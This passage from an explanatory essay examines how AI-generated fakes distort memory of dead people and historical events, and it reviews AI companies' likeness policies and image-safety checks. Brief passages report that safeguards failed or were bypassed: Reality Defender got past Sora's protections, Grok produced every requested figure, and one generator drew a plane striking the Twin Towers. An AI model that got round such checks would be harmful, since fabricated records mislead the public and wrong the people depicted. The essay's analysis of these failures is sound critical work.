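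The note seems to have helped, but people who saw it still gave significantly higher estimates than people who saw the real picture. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the altered picture without a note. Most of them had probably read the note, since 27 of 32 people in a separate check could roughly describe its content.

Nash then ran two experiments with pictures of the 2011 royal wedding and made some of the fakes deliberately bad, including one in which a police motorcycle had no front wheel. Across all three experiments, convincing fakes raised estimates of the number of protesters by 0.70 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while fakes that were obvious or carried the note raised them by 0.50. The best guess is that exposing the fake removed a little over a quarter of its effect, but the results are also consistent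 with no reduction or a reduction of more than half.

The effect was modest. Even people who saw the altered torch relay with no warning typically thought only 3.5% of the spectators were protesters. The fakes had no reliable effect on how much people supported the wedding, or on whether they would attend or protest at a similar event. These findings make Loftus's phrase about human engineering look too strong. They also contrast with those of Sacchi and colleagues, whose altered picture of Rome made people less willing to join protests.

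Labels on AI pictures may do no better. Pataranutaporn and colleagues put the label "AI-enhanced image" on the second set for all four groups, so their experiment can't show whether the label reduced errors. It does show that edited pictures misled people despite the label. But the label was vague, since "enhanced" could mean brighter colours, and it didn't indicate which details were false.

People are better at identifying a fake when someone tells them they have seen one. When Slate told its readers that one of the four events was false, 63% picked the right one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But 24% of all readers had said they remembered the invented event and then failed to identify it. In the film experiment, people who learned that some remakes might be invented rated the real ones 66 out of 100 for truthfulness on average and the invented ones 30. Nash cites earlier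 research showing that warning people before they see misleading information usually reduces its influence but doesn't eliminate it. A specific warning before a clip therefore seems likely to work better than a small label in the corner, though none of these experiments compared the two.

These results suggest that a fake may harm the public even when it is clearly labelled. A viewer who reads the label on Holt's recantation may still think it a little more likely that Holt had doubts. Some recent research on AI pictures, such as Farooq and de Vreese's *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* (2026), examines how people judge whether an image is authentic. But Nash's badly made fakes influenced people even though the flaws were hard to miss.

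### Events nobody alive witnessed

Invented footage of the distant past is now common enough that DW's *Fact check* (2026) used three fake "historical" videos to teach readers how to spot it. Hardly anyone alive could falsely remember attending Pruitt's 1934 speech, but people could hold false beliefs about what he did there or falsely remember seeing a newsreel of it. Nash's estimates of changed beliefs are therefore probably a better guide to the effect of fake history than the high rates of false memory among Slate's readers.

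There is some evidence that fakes can change beliefs about events people didn't live through. The Italian students were small children in 1989, so most of what they knew about Tiananmen Square must have come from pictures, teachers and other people. The altered photograph changed their estimates of the crowd, and the pictures had a similar effect on older adults, who could remember the news at the time. The film experiment is also a reasonable comparison, since many participants were children when the invented remakes supposedly came out, and people often know old films only by reputation.

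Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate the effect in some ways. Participants look carefully at every picture, and a caption from a researcher or a respected magazine gives them a reason to trust it. On a phone they might scroll past the same picture or read a comment that exposes it. But each experiment showed each fake only briefly, whereas people can see the same fake online many times. Nash reviews research showing that repetition makes false statements seem truer, even when people initially know they are false.

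Knowing a lot of history may not protect people much against false memories. Slate readers who remembered more of the real events were also more likely to remember the invented one. Frenda and colleagues suggest that political awareness can make people more susceptible, though some readers may just have been more inclined to say they remembered things.

None of these experiments used a digital replica of a dead leader, so any estimate of how one would affect people's view of Martin Luther King Jr. or Pruitt is partly guesswork. The effect is probably greater for Pruitt. Most viewers have already seen real film of King, and a fake has to compete with it. No film of Pruitt's speech exists, so an animation could be the only moving picture of it that many people ever see.

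## What happens to a society's knowledge of its past?

Most of what anyone knows about the past comes from other people, so fakes can damage a society's knowledge of history without giving many individuals a false memory. Since 2025, spammers have been posting many fake photographs of Holocaust victims on Facebook, and some readers now accuse the Auschwitz Memorial of using AI when it posts real ones. It is much less clear whether the public knows less history as a result.

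### How societies remember

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued in *The Social Frameworks of Memory* (1925) that people remember as members of groups, and that a group keeps rebuilding its collective memory around what it cares about now. A family, for example, retells certain stories at every wedding until grandchildren who didn't witness the events can tell them too, and it drops the stories that no longer matter.

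The Egyptologist Jan Assmann distinguished *communicative memory*, which people pass on in conversation, from *cultural memory*, which a society keeps in books, monuments and ceremonies. Communicative memory lasts eighty to a hundred years, roughly as long as people can hear about an event from someone who knew a witness. After that, a society depends on cultural memory and on the teachers, curators and other specialists who look after it. The Holocaust is now reaching that point, because few survivors are still alive.

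Aleida Assmann, a literary scholar who worked closely with him, also distinguished the *canon*, the small part of the past that a society keeps in circulation, from the *archive*, the stored material it rarely looks at. The archive matters because it lets people correct the canon. A historian can find a forgotten letter there and show that a famous story is wrong.

Someone has to select what a society remembers, repeat it, and correct it when it is wrong. Until recently, editors, teachers and curators did most of this work, though not always honestly, as the retouched Soviet photographs show. Social media feeds now do much of the selecting and repeating, and they favour posts that get a reaction, whether or not they are true.

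Generative AI adds material that was never in the archive. Andrew Hoskins, who studies media and memory, argues in *AI and Memory* (2024) that generative AI can produce a past that nobody ever remembered. He thinks it gives people new ways to shape their memories but also weakens their control over them. Societies have always passed on some pasts that nobody lived through, such as the legends of King Arthur, but legends took generations to spread and didn't look like photographs.

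Chatbots can also lead people to bypass archives and museums. A survey in *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) found that 18.6% of 1,000 Americans and 12.7% of 1,000 Germans had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. A search engine sends people to other websites, but a chatbot answers directly, so its users have less reason to visit a memorial's website, where they might find a correction to a wrong answer.

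### Invented victims

A 2025 Facebook post shows a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and identifies her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz. According to Malay Mail's *‘Fantasy-land Auschwitz’* (2025), there was no such victim, and an AI model made the picture. *Holocaust for Sale*, from EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, found other posts in which someone had used AI to alter portraits of real people from the Auschwitz museum's page.

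Some of the people in these posts are still alive. In *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, Summers checked a post about Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland. Its supposed photograph of him at eight leaves out the glasses he wore, and its text describes him going to Auschwitz, which he never reached because his train was rerouted after bombing destroyed a bridge. "It is made up, but not totally," Kraus said. He can correct the post, and he has written a memoir. Olga Horak, who survived five camps, died in 2024, so her grandson had to explain that the face in her supposed portrait wasn't hers.

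People make much of this material for money. In August 2025 the BBC traced many of the Holocaust pictures to a network of content creators in Pakistan exploiting a Facebook scheme that pays users for popular posts. One account posted screenshots suggesting it had earned $20,000 from such schemes and had reached 1.2 billion views in four months, though the BBC could not verify anyone's earnings. Fazal Rahman, a creator who said he made no Holocaust images, estimated that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month, and that a view from the West was worth eight times as much as one from Asia. He didn't know what the word "Holocaust" meant when the BBC first asked. In one instructional video, the presenter asks a chatbot for historical events to post about, and the Holocaust is among its suggestions.

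The money also affects which stories people see. In *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Possin (2026) analysed 100 AI-generated posts from June to early August 2026, mostly about the Neuengamme camp near Hamburg. Nearly all were in English, and the most common stories were hopeful accounts of liberation and prisoners helping each other. The Nazis deported roughly 1.3 million people to Auschwitz, and about 1.1 million of them died there, so a feed full of joyful reunions would mislead people even if every scene in it were plausible.

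Some fakes have a political purpose. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, points to pictures of well-fed prisoners, which suggest the camps weren't so bad. CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026) also quotes Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, who said some sites were posting such content once a minute.

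AI-generated content has misrepresented Jonestown as well as the Holocaust. More than 900 members of an American religious movement died at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978, most of them by poison. San Diego State University's *Jonestown Tragedy Deluged in AI Slop* describes videos in which some guards wear Nazi regalia and a narrator wrongly claims that guards hunted down and executed people who fled into the jungle.

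### The memorials' protest

In May 2025 the Auschwitz museum called the invented portraits "a profound act of disrespect" to the victims, as JNS's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims* reports, and contacted Meta about a Facebook page called "90's History". Some of the pages the museum had flagged were still up months later. Meta removed several after the BBC asked about them, but said the pictures themselves did not violate its content policies. The accounts had broken its rules against spam and inauthentic behaviour, and some of the pages had previously posed as American fire departments. By this reasoning, someone who invented victims under their own name, on a page with an honest history, might not have broken any rule.

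On 13 January 2026 German memorials, archives and museums published an open letter to social media platforms. The signatories included the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald and Dachau, the Arolsen Archives, which hold records on victims of Nazi persecution, and the Jewish Museum Berlin. The text, in the Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), asks platforms to:

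1. act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it;
2. let users report such content as misinformation;
3. exclude accounts that spread it from all schemes that pay for content;
4. label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the poster breaks the labelling rule;
5. work with memorials, archives and experts to improve detection.

The letter accepts that AI can be useful in teaching history, but warns that users who see many fakes could start to doubt genuine documents. Rinke and Mackenzie of Reuters report that Wolfram Weimer, Germany's culture minister, supported labelling fakes and, where necessary, removing them.

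Two weeks later, Groschek said none of the American companies had replied. TikTok replied that it wanted to stop paying the accounts concerned and introduce automated verification. The media researcher Jan-Hinrik Schmidt, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), thinks platforms have little interest in regulating content because Donald Trump and his allies are quick to call any intervention an attack on free expression.

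That summer, platforms had still labelled only 34% of the posts in Possin's sample as AI-generated, and only 16% of the videos. The sample was small and centred on one camp, so the figures for Facebook as a whole could be quite different. On 9 August the Auschwitz museum complained again that platforms were letting fabricated pictures spread without effective moderation or clear warnings.

Of the five demands, cutting off payment looks the most promising. The memory experiments suggest that labels only partly reduce a fake picture's influence, but a creator motivated by money has no reason to make a picture that earns nothing. Cutting off payment would do little to deter Holocaust deniers, who don't need to be paid. The demand for proactive removal carries more risk, because "distorts history" could cover a lot. Makhortykh mentions as a promising use an AI-generated film project about an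 Auschwitz laundry, by students and staff at a German film university. An automated filter might not be able to distinguish it from spam.

### After Dolly Parton's death

The American country singer Dolly Parton died on 25 August 2026, aged 80 (Hall, 2026, *Dolly Parton, beloved music star, actor and philanthropist, dies at 80*, Associated Press). Two days later, President Trump posted an AI image of himself with her. Novak (2026), in *Dolly Parton's Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop*, found no evidence that they had ever met. Others posted a song she had supposedly recorded with Elvis Presley and Whitney Houston, and a video of her arriving in heaven to find Tupac Shakur, Michael Jackson and Marilyn Monroe. In 2023 Parton had said, "I hope nobody can ever replicate me or what I do."

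Dolly Parton's sister Stella complained on 4 September of "endless garbage being posted everyday". *Dolly Parton’s Sister, Stella, Calls Out “Fake AI Garbage”* (Bland, 2026) reports that some of it purported to be real statements from Dolly, and that Stella pointed out her sister didn't address "politics, religion and individuals in the public eye". Fake statements could do more lasting harm than the heaven videos, which nobody could mistake for news. Parton's refusal to take sides was a large part of her public character, and a few convincing fake quotations could change how later fans understand her.

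A fake about a dead person can depict someone else. In one clip, the singer Miley Cyrus says that her godmother, Dolly Parton, left her an entire fortune. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Miley Cyrus Saying Dolly Parton Left Her Entire Fortune* (2026) reported that a detection tool rated the clip as very likely AI-generated and that no credible news organisation had reported such a bequest. A law that protects only Parton's voice and likeness would not help Parton's heirs in this case, because the clip imitates Cyrus, who is alive.

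This business also targets living celebrities. EBU Spotlight's *'I ain't dead yet!'* describes AI images of Parton on her deathbed that circulated while she was alive, and similar videos that sent fans to fake news sites. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, YouTube channels posted tribute songs supposedly by Ed Sheeran and Justin Bieber. The Star's *YouTube users trip over fake AI tributes to Charlie Kirk* (2025) found thousands of comments, many thanking the singers for songs they never made.

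### Suharto campaigns again

Political parties have also used AI-generated videos of the dead. In January 2024, a few weeks before Indonesia's general election, Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted one in which Suharto, who died in 2008, asks people to vote for the party's candidates. CNN reported that the video had more than four million views on X. Suharto came to power as the army and its allies killed at least half a million people accused of being communists, and he ruled Indonesia for more than thirty years with Golkar as his political machine.

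The clip is a better example of selective history than of deception, since Aksa openly said that he had used AI and hardly anyone can have thought Suharto was alive. It showed the dictator as a kindly elder statesman and didn't mention the killings. About half the voters were 40 or younger, so many had been children when Suharto fell in 1998 and knew him mainly from what others told them. Golkar's presidential candidate, Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's former son-in-law, won the election, and in November 2025 he declared Suharto a national hero. Nobody can say how much the clip contributed to either event, and Suharto had plenty of admirers before it.

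In Germany, the Social Democratic Party used AI to give a voice to a woman whom the Nazis persecuted. Ginsburg (2026), in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, called this a sacrilege. The party presumably meant to commemorate her, but it also attributed words to someone who could not disagree with them.

### Do recordings keep people honest?

The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings support our trust in what people tell us. Recordings can show that a statement is false, and they also discourage lying because people are more careful about what they say when they know a recording might surface. Rini fears that testimony will become less reliable if convincing fakes take away both checks.

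The Watergate scandal illustrates the first check. In 1973 John Dean, Richard Nixon's former lawyer, testified that the president had taken part in covering up a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. Nixon denied it, and for a year it was largely one man's word against another's. Then a tape came out in which Nixon approved a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the investigation, and he resigned within days. If he could have plausibly called the tape a fake, historians might still be arguing about whether Dean told the truth.

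Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. A video carries information about an event if people are more likely to come across it when the event happened than when it didn't. As fakes become common, people become more likely to come across such a video even when the event didn't happen, so the video is weaker evidence that it did.

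Suppose that the clip of Samuel Pruitt, the invented labour leader, telling strikers to take up arms has just surfaced. From his letters and other people's memoirs, a historian thinks there is a 10% chance that he ever made such a speech. If he did, there is a 20% chance that someone filmed it and that the film has come to light. Someone may also have faked such a clip, with a probability *f* that is the same whether or not he gave the speech. Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a belief on new evidence, then says

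odds after = odds before × P(clip if he gave the speech) ÷ P(clip if he didn't).

The prior odds are 1 to 9. If he didn't give the speech, any clip is fake, so the probability that a clip exists is *f*. If he did, a clip could be real or fake, and the probability that at least one exists is 1 − 0.8 × (1 − *f*).

| Chance that someone has faked such a clip | Chance of a clip if he gave the speech | How many times likelier than if he didn't | What the historian should believe afterwards |
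|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 201 | 96% |
| 2% | 21.6% | 10.8 | 55% |
| 20% | 36% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 12% |

The clip should raise a historian's confidence that Pruitt called for violence from 10% to 96% when fakes are rare, but only to 17% when there is a one-in-five chance of a fake. A historian who still reacted as if fakes were rare would be almost certain of something that is probably false. The loss is just as great if the clip is genuine, because Pruitt did call for violence and the best evidence of it is now very weak.

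Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks people with such worries overrate recordings. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) he argues that people could trust recordings only because social norms governed how others made and used them, and that photographers have been faking pictures since the nineteenth century. He accepts that deepfakes are a problem but sees them as part of a wider problem with how societies organise knowledge, and he thinks proposed solutions have focused too much on technology.

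People believed the Nixon tapes because a White House aide had described the recording system under oath, courts had ordered the president to hand the tapes over, and experts had examined them. A panel concluded that an eighteen-and-a-half-minute gap in one tape came from at least five separate erasures. People have similar reasons to believe four photographs that prisoners took in secret near the gas chambers at Auschwitz in August 1944. Members of the camp's resistance smuggled out the film in a toothpaste tube with an explanatory note, and the pictures fit survivors' testimony and the remains of the site. An AI model could easily make four pictures like these, but they wouldn't come with a real history of who took them and how they got out of the camp.

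The calculation allows for this, because it depends on the chance that a fake would turn up where this clip did. If an archivist found the Pruitt clip on a reel that had sat in a newsreel company's vault since the 1930s, that chance would be tiny, and the historian could again be about 96% sure. Fallis can accept this too, so he and Habgood-Coote disagree more about how much evidence will keep a good provenance than about how evidence works.

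Habgood-Coote seems to be right about archives and courts, which still check where things come from. He is less convincing about Facebook, where the norms he describes barely exist and most people who saw the picture of Hannelore Kaufmann had no way to ask who took it. He might reply that the fault is in Facebook and not in video, but a society that learns much of its history on Facebook still has the problem.

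### Dismissing the truth as fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by calling genuine evidence fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then read responses that the researchers had made up. In some, the politician said it was hard to know what was true any more, to create doubt, and in others he blamed his opponents for spreading lies, to rally supporters.

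Both kinds of response raised support for the politician, among supporters and opponents alike, and helped him more than apologising or staying silent. But this worked mainly when participants had read about the scandal. When they had watched a video of it, calling it fake had little effect. The false claims didn't reduce people's trust in the media generally.

When Schiff and colleagues ran these experiments, video still served as the check on testimony that Rini describes. But anyone with a phone can now make a realistic clip in a minute, so denying a video may well be more effective than it was then. The experiments also concerned living politicians facing current scandals. People who deny an event from the 1940s are in a different position, since they can dismiss documents one at a time and there may be no witnesses left to answer them.

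There is less evidence on historical material. Pawel Sawicki of the Auschwitz Memorial told the BBC that people had begun commenting "oh, this is an AI-generated photograph" under its posts. The comments show that some people doubt the photographs, but not how common this is or whether they would have believed them without AI. Wagner says that some young visitors to the camps, particularly those from rural parts of eastern Germany where far-right thinking is dominant, have picked up the attitudes of people who deny or trivialise the Holocaust. He can't easily separate the effect of AI pictures on these visitors from that of their surroundings.

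A fake can also undermine a true story. In *Anne Frank statue graffiti image is an AI-generated fake*, Summers examined a picture from November 2026 that shows a masked activist spraying "Free Palestine" on a statue of Anne Frank in Amsterdam. The picture is AI-generated, but pro-Palestinian activists have vandalised an Anne Frank statue in the city several times. People who learn only that the picture is fake may conclude that the vandalism never happened.

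### Fakes in the sources

Fakes can do lasting harm if they get into the sources people use to check facts, and they have already appeared in search results. In September 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Google's top image for "tank man", the protester in the Tiananmen Square photograph, was an AI-generated selfie of him. Few people would mistake the selfie for a photograph from 1989, but a search engine that ranks it above one of the world's most famous news pictures could also rank a plausible fake above an obscure original.

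Reference works are vulnerable as well. For most of 2023, English Wikipedia carried a long article on Amberlisihar, an Ottoman fortress that never existed, before volunteer editors deleted it. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff (2024) estimated that more than 5% of the English articles created in August 2024 contained a lot of AI-written text. Much of that text may be accurate, but volunteers still have to check it. Archives now face a similar burden from requests for records that chatbots invented.

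Models trained on text from other models may learn their mistakes. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by its previous version. When prompted with a passage about medieval church building, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits. Rare material disappeared first, because each model slightly underrepresented it and the next one learned from what was left. If this happened to large models, lesser-known massacres would disappear from their answers long before Auschwitz did.

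But developers don't train models this way. They mix generated text with a large amount of human writing, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse when they added generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. A false claim repeated on many websites is probably a greater danger than general collapse, because a model can't easily tell fifty independent sources from fifty copies of one. It isn't known whether any chatbot now presents Hannelore Kaufmann as a real victim.

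Archives have begun to mark what is genuine, which may be easier than finding everything that is fake. Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen* reports that in October 2026 the German government and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, announced €100,000 and €300,000 respectively for the Global Authentic Memory Initiative. Its system gives each digitised item a digital fingerprint, a timestamp and the institution's signature, so anyone can check where a file came from and whether it has changed. The Dachau and Flossenbürg memorials have run pilots. Search engines and AI developers could use these signatures to favour genuine photographs. But most surviving photographs from the twentieth century are in family albums and small local collections and will never be signed. If people come to treat a missing signature as a sign of forgery, a survivor's snapshots will be easier to dismiss.

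## What rules do AI companies and platforms apply now?

Most AI companies write their rules on imitation with living people in mind. Google is the main exception, because its policy explicitly mentions dead people. YouTube, which Google owns, has the most specific rule, and the voice company ElevenLabs licenses dead performers' voices through their estates. Other companies' rules depend on consent, which the dead can't give, or on whether the user meant to deceive. None of the written policies of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, Character.AI and ElevenLabs sets a number of years after which anyone may depict a dead person.

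### Consent and deception

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from deceptively impersonating anyone, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure. The invented hospital clip of Senator Marian Holt breaks this rule if its maker passes it off as real, however long ago she died and whatever her heirs think. The rule does not apply if the clip is clearly labelled, even if her widower hates it. It protects viewers more than it protects Holt. A labelled clip of Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises could still break Google's separate ban on hateful content.

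OpenAI's rules on likenesses rely on consent. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The *Service terms* (2026) are stricter. They prohibit reproducing any person's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights", and don't mention realism. Neither document mentions the dead. Taken literally, the service terms would forbid a picture of Julius Caesar. "All necessary rights" suggests that an estate could give permission instead, but in some countries, such as Britain, no general right over a person's likeness survives death, so there may be nobody to ask. It isn't clear whether a user then needs no permission or can never get it.

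OpenAI has not applied the literal reading to its own products. According to OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), ChatGPT could often depict public figures from a written prompt, and those who objected could fill in a form. Before it closed, Sora also let users depict historical figures by default.

The OpenAI and Google rules also differ on whether intent matters. Suppose someone makes an unlabelled newsreel of Samuel Pruitt, the invented labour leader, to amuse his friends, and it leaks online. He may not have broken Google's rule, because he didn't mean to deceive anyone, but he has probably broken OpenAI's, which depends on whether the result could pass for authentic.

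xAI's policy now appears under the name SpaceXSI. The version that SpaceXSI (2026) put into force on 14 August bars users from deceptively impersonating a real person, or showing someone in a defamatory way or in a false light. It lists these as violations of a person's privacy or publicity rights. In the United States those rights often end at death, so a user could argue that none of this protects Pruitt. A different clause might. It prohibits fabricating or materially misrepresenting "documents, records, identities, credentials, signatures, endorsements, evidence". Its authors were probably thinking of forged passports and contracts, but a fake newsreel is a fabricated record too, and the clause doesn't depend on who appears in it. OpenAI and Google prohibit deception in general but have no clause as direct as this.

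The acceptable use policy that Meta attached to its Llama 4 models in 2025 bars impersonating another individual "without consent, authorization, or legal right". This wording allows impersonation with an estate's permission, and perhaps by anyone where the law does not protect the dead. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bars impersonating real people to mislead others about who produced something. Neither policy has a rule on the dead. Anthropic's Claude mostly produces text, so its treatment of the dead is mainly a question of persona chatbots and invented quotations.

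Character.AI, where users build persona chatbots for one another, has had trouble enforcing a broad ban on impersonation. In 2024 its terms forbade impersonating "any person or entity", but Fortune (2025) recounts that the BBC found bots that year imitating two dead British teenagers, Brianna Ghey, who was murdered by two other teenagers, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14. Both were private people, and the bots were indefensible. But the ban would also rule out the site's Albert Einstein chatbot, so the company was evidently not applying it literally.

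### Who can object, and what counts as an excuse

Google has a complaint form for people whose likeness someone has used in its Gemini app. A successful complaint may lead Google to restrict the account of whoever made the clip, but the form can't be used to request the clip's removal. The person complaining must be an adult and take a live selfie so that Google can verify that they are the person shown, which Holt's widower can't do. He could report the clip as illegal content through another form, but he would have to rely on his country's law.

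The other complaint forms are also written for living victims. ElevenLabs (2026) invites reports from people who believe someone has used their voice without consent. OpenAI's 2025 form was for public figures who didn't want ChatGPT to depict them. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, explained in Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company set up an opt-out list because it did not want to judge who was "important enough" for protection. The list treats all public figures alike, but dead people can't add themselves to it. OpenAI gave estates a say over Sora in October 2025, but its current usage policies and service terms don't mention estates.

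OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a filter that blocks attempts to generate music imitating "living artists". That description did not cover new songs in the style of dead artists such as Elvis Presley.

Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A history teacher can't know in advance whether her animation qualifies. OpenAI can exempt approved partners case by case but has no general exception for teaching or satire. It also bans using its tools for political campaigning, so a party that used them to make an advertisement like Golkar's Suharto video would break the rules even if Suharto's family approved.

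| Company | Are the dead mentioned? | Who can object? | Realism, satire and teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Public figures themselves, through the 2025 form. Estates, for Sora only | Bars likenesses that could pass for authentic. No general exception for satire or teaching |
| Google | Yes | The person shown, after a selfie check | Bars undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive. Possible exceptions for education, documentary, science and art |
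| Meta (Llama 4) | No | No separate process for likenesses | Bars impersonation without consent, authorisation or a legal right |
| xAI | No | Anyone, by reporting an output | Bars deceptive impersonation and fabricated records. No exception for satire or teaching |
| Anthropic | No | No separate process for likenesses | Bars impersonation that misleads |
| Character.AI | Not separately | Anyone, by reporting a character | Bars all impersonation on paper |
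| ElevenLabs | Yes, in its licensing marketplace | The person whose voice it is. Estates approve each licensed use | The same approval process for advertising, film and teaching |

### How OpenAI checks a picture

A written rule matters only if something enforces it while people use the system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks on the company's image generator. A user might, for example, ask for a 1930s press photograph of Pruitt handing out rifles.

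1. Before generation, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it.
2. If the request passes, a second model examines the text together with any pictures the user uploaded, and can stop the process.
3. After generation, the second model examines the finished picture and can withhold it.

Examining text and pictures together is useful because each may be harmless alone but harmful in combination. For example, "Make her smile" is an ordinary request for most portraits, but not for a portrait of a prisoner at Tuol Sleng.

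The checks on prompts and images overlap a good deal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), on the previous version, describes a test in which 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of them, and the prompt check caught 529, including 60 that the image check missed. Together they caught 658, or 96%. In a slower mode that reasons first, the generator made far fewer pictures that broke the rules, but the checks caught a smaller share of them, 87.5%. About 0.8% of all pictures made in that mode broke the rules and got through, compared with about 0.9% (27 pictures) in the ordinary mode.

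For version 2.5, OpenAI reports results by type of harm and puts fabricated depictions of real people in a category called "Other". The table gives results for the two new models and the old one.

| "Other" category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

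OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations, so 1.64% is far higher than the rate in ordinary use. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, which means the new models may be no safer than the old one on this measure.

These figures are almost no help in judging how the model treats the dead. The category also contains religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the model, and requests based on uploaded images, and OpenAI gives no separate result for fabricated people, let alone dead ones. The grader also counts a picture as unsafe only if it breaks OpenAI's policies. Those policies don't mention the dead, so a flattering fake of Pruitt shaking hands with the governor could easily count as safe. The checks are also weaker for someone like Pruitt, because a model that can recognise King may not know that an obscure union leader was a real person, or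 that he preached non-violence.

The system card warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of "real people, places or events", so the danger it describes extends beyond faces.

### What outsiders got the systems to produce

In October 2025 the Tow Center at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok produced all of them, Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT produced about half. Google's Gemini, recently one of the strictest, would by then draw Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Sora refused to show anyone who hadn't registered their likeness, though the detection company Reality Defender had bypassed its protections within a day of launch.

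The test is more than a year old, and everyone the article names was alive at the time. Extending the findings to the dead would be misleading, because Sora, the strictest system tested, let strangers animate King. Grok's result is more relevant to the dead, because a company that lets users depict any living politician is unlikely to be stricter about a dead one.

The free version of Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, didn't refuse when reporters asked for a plane flying into the Twin Towers, according to The Verge's *Google's nano banana pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*. Filters that look for famous faces can't catch such a picture because it has no famous person in it. Google Cloud, which sells Google's video model Veo to developers, lists a "Celebrity" filter for Veo that rejects photorealistic depictions of a "prominent person" but allows approved customers to make them.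 The documentation doesn't explain whether someone still counts as prominent after death.

### Dead performers for hire

ElevenLabs opened its Iconic Marketplace in November 2025 with 28 voices, according to The Decoder. The catalogue in ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* now includes 26 real people, most of them dead, alongside toys and film robots such as Optimus Prime. The people include Judy Garland, John Wayne, Laurence Olivier, Maya Angelou and the physicists Robert Oppenheimer and Richard Feynman. To use a voice, a customer describes the project, its audience and the intended use. If the rights holder approves, the two sides agree a contract. This is an opt-in system, unlike the one estates had on Sora.

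ElevenLabs' licensing process protects families well but does little to protect the historical record. An estate can consider a project's "brand fit", so a critical documentary may find it harder to license a voice than an advertiser does. As ElevenLabs describes the process, it doesn't require the words to be ones the person said or wrote. Historians still argue over how far Oppenheimer regretted the atomic bomb, but a licensed replica of his voice could give a definite answer in a newly written line.

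The voices may involve guesswork. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* describes the voices of Thomas Edison and Mark Twain as reconstructed from archival recordings. Many recordings of Edison survive, but historians know of none of Twain, so whoever made his voice must have imagined it, perhaps from descriptions of his drawl or an actor's imitation. The catalogue no longer lists Twain.

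Licensing also lets private control outlast legal rights. Edison died in 1931, so even California's 70-year right would have ended in 2001 if he had lived there. Yet ElevenLabs' customers need a rights holder's approval to use his voice. They can't easily clone it themselves on the same service either. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, describes a technical block on cloning celebrities' voices. A historian who wants to have Edison's voice read one of his letters may therefore need permission that no court would require.

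### YouTube's rule

Since 10 February 2025, YouTube's harassment policy has banned content that "realistically simulates deceased individuals describing their death or violence experienced". A narrower rule from January 2024 covered dead children and the victims of deadly or well-documented violent events. YouTube introduced that rule after a trend of true-crime videos in which AI-generated children described their own murders.

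This is the clearest platform rule on the dead. It applies whether or not an heir complains, the person was famous or anyone was fooled, and it has no time limit. It is also blunt. As worded, it covers a realistic Lincoln describing the shot at Ford's Theatre and a generated Holocaust survivor describing a beating, but not Pinchas Gutter's recorded answers, because those aren't simulated. It probably doesn't cover the Holt clip, in which she appears to be dying but talks about executions, not her own death.

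Most fakes of the dead therefore fall under YouTube's other rules. Its *Impersonation policy* mainly covers channels that pretend to belong to someone else, and the company considers parody, satire and the person's public status. No equivalent rule on Meta's platforms caught the invented Holocaust victims.

### Metadata and watermarks

Almost all of these rules assume that people can tell which pictures a model made. Companies use two main techniques to mark these pictures, but both kinds of mark can be lost or removed.

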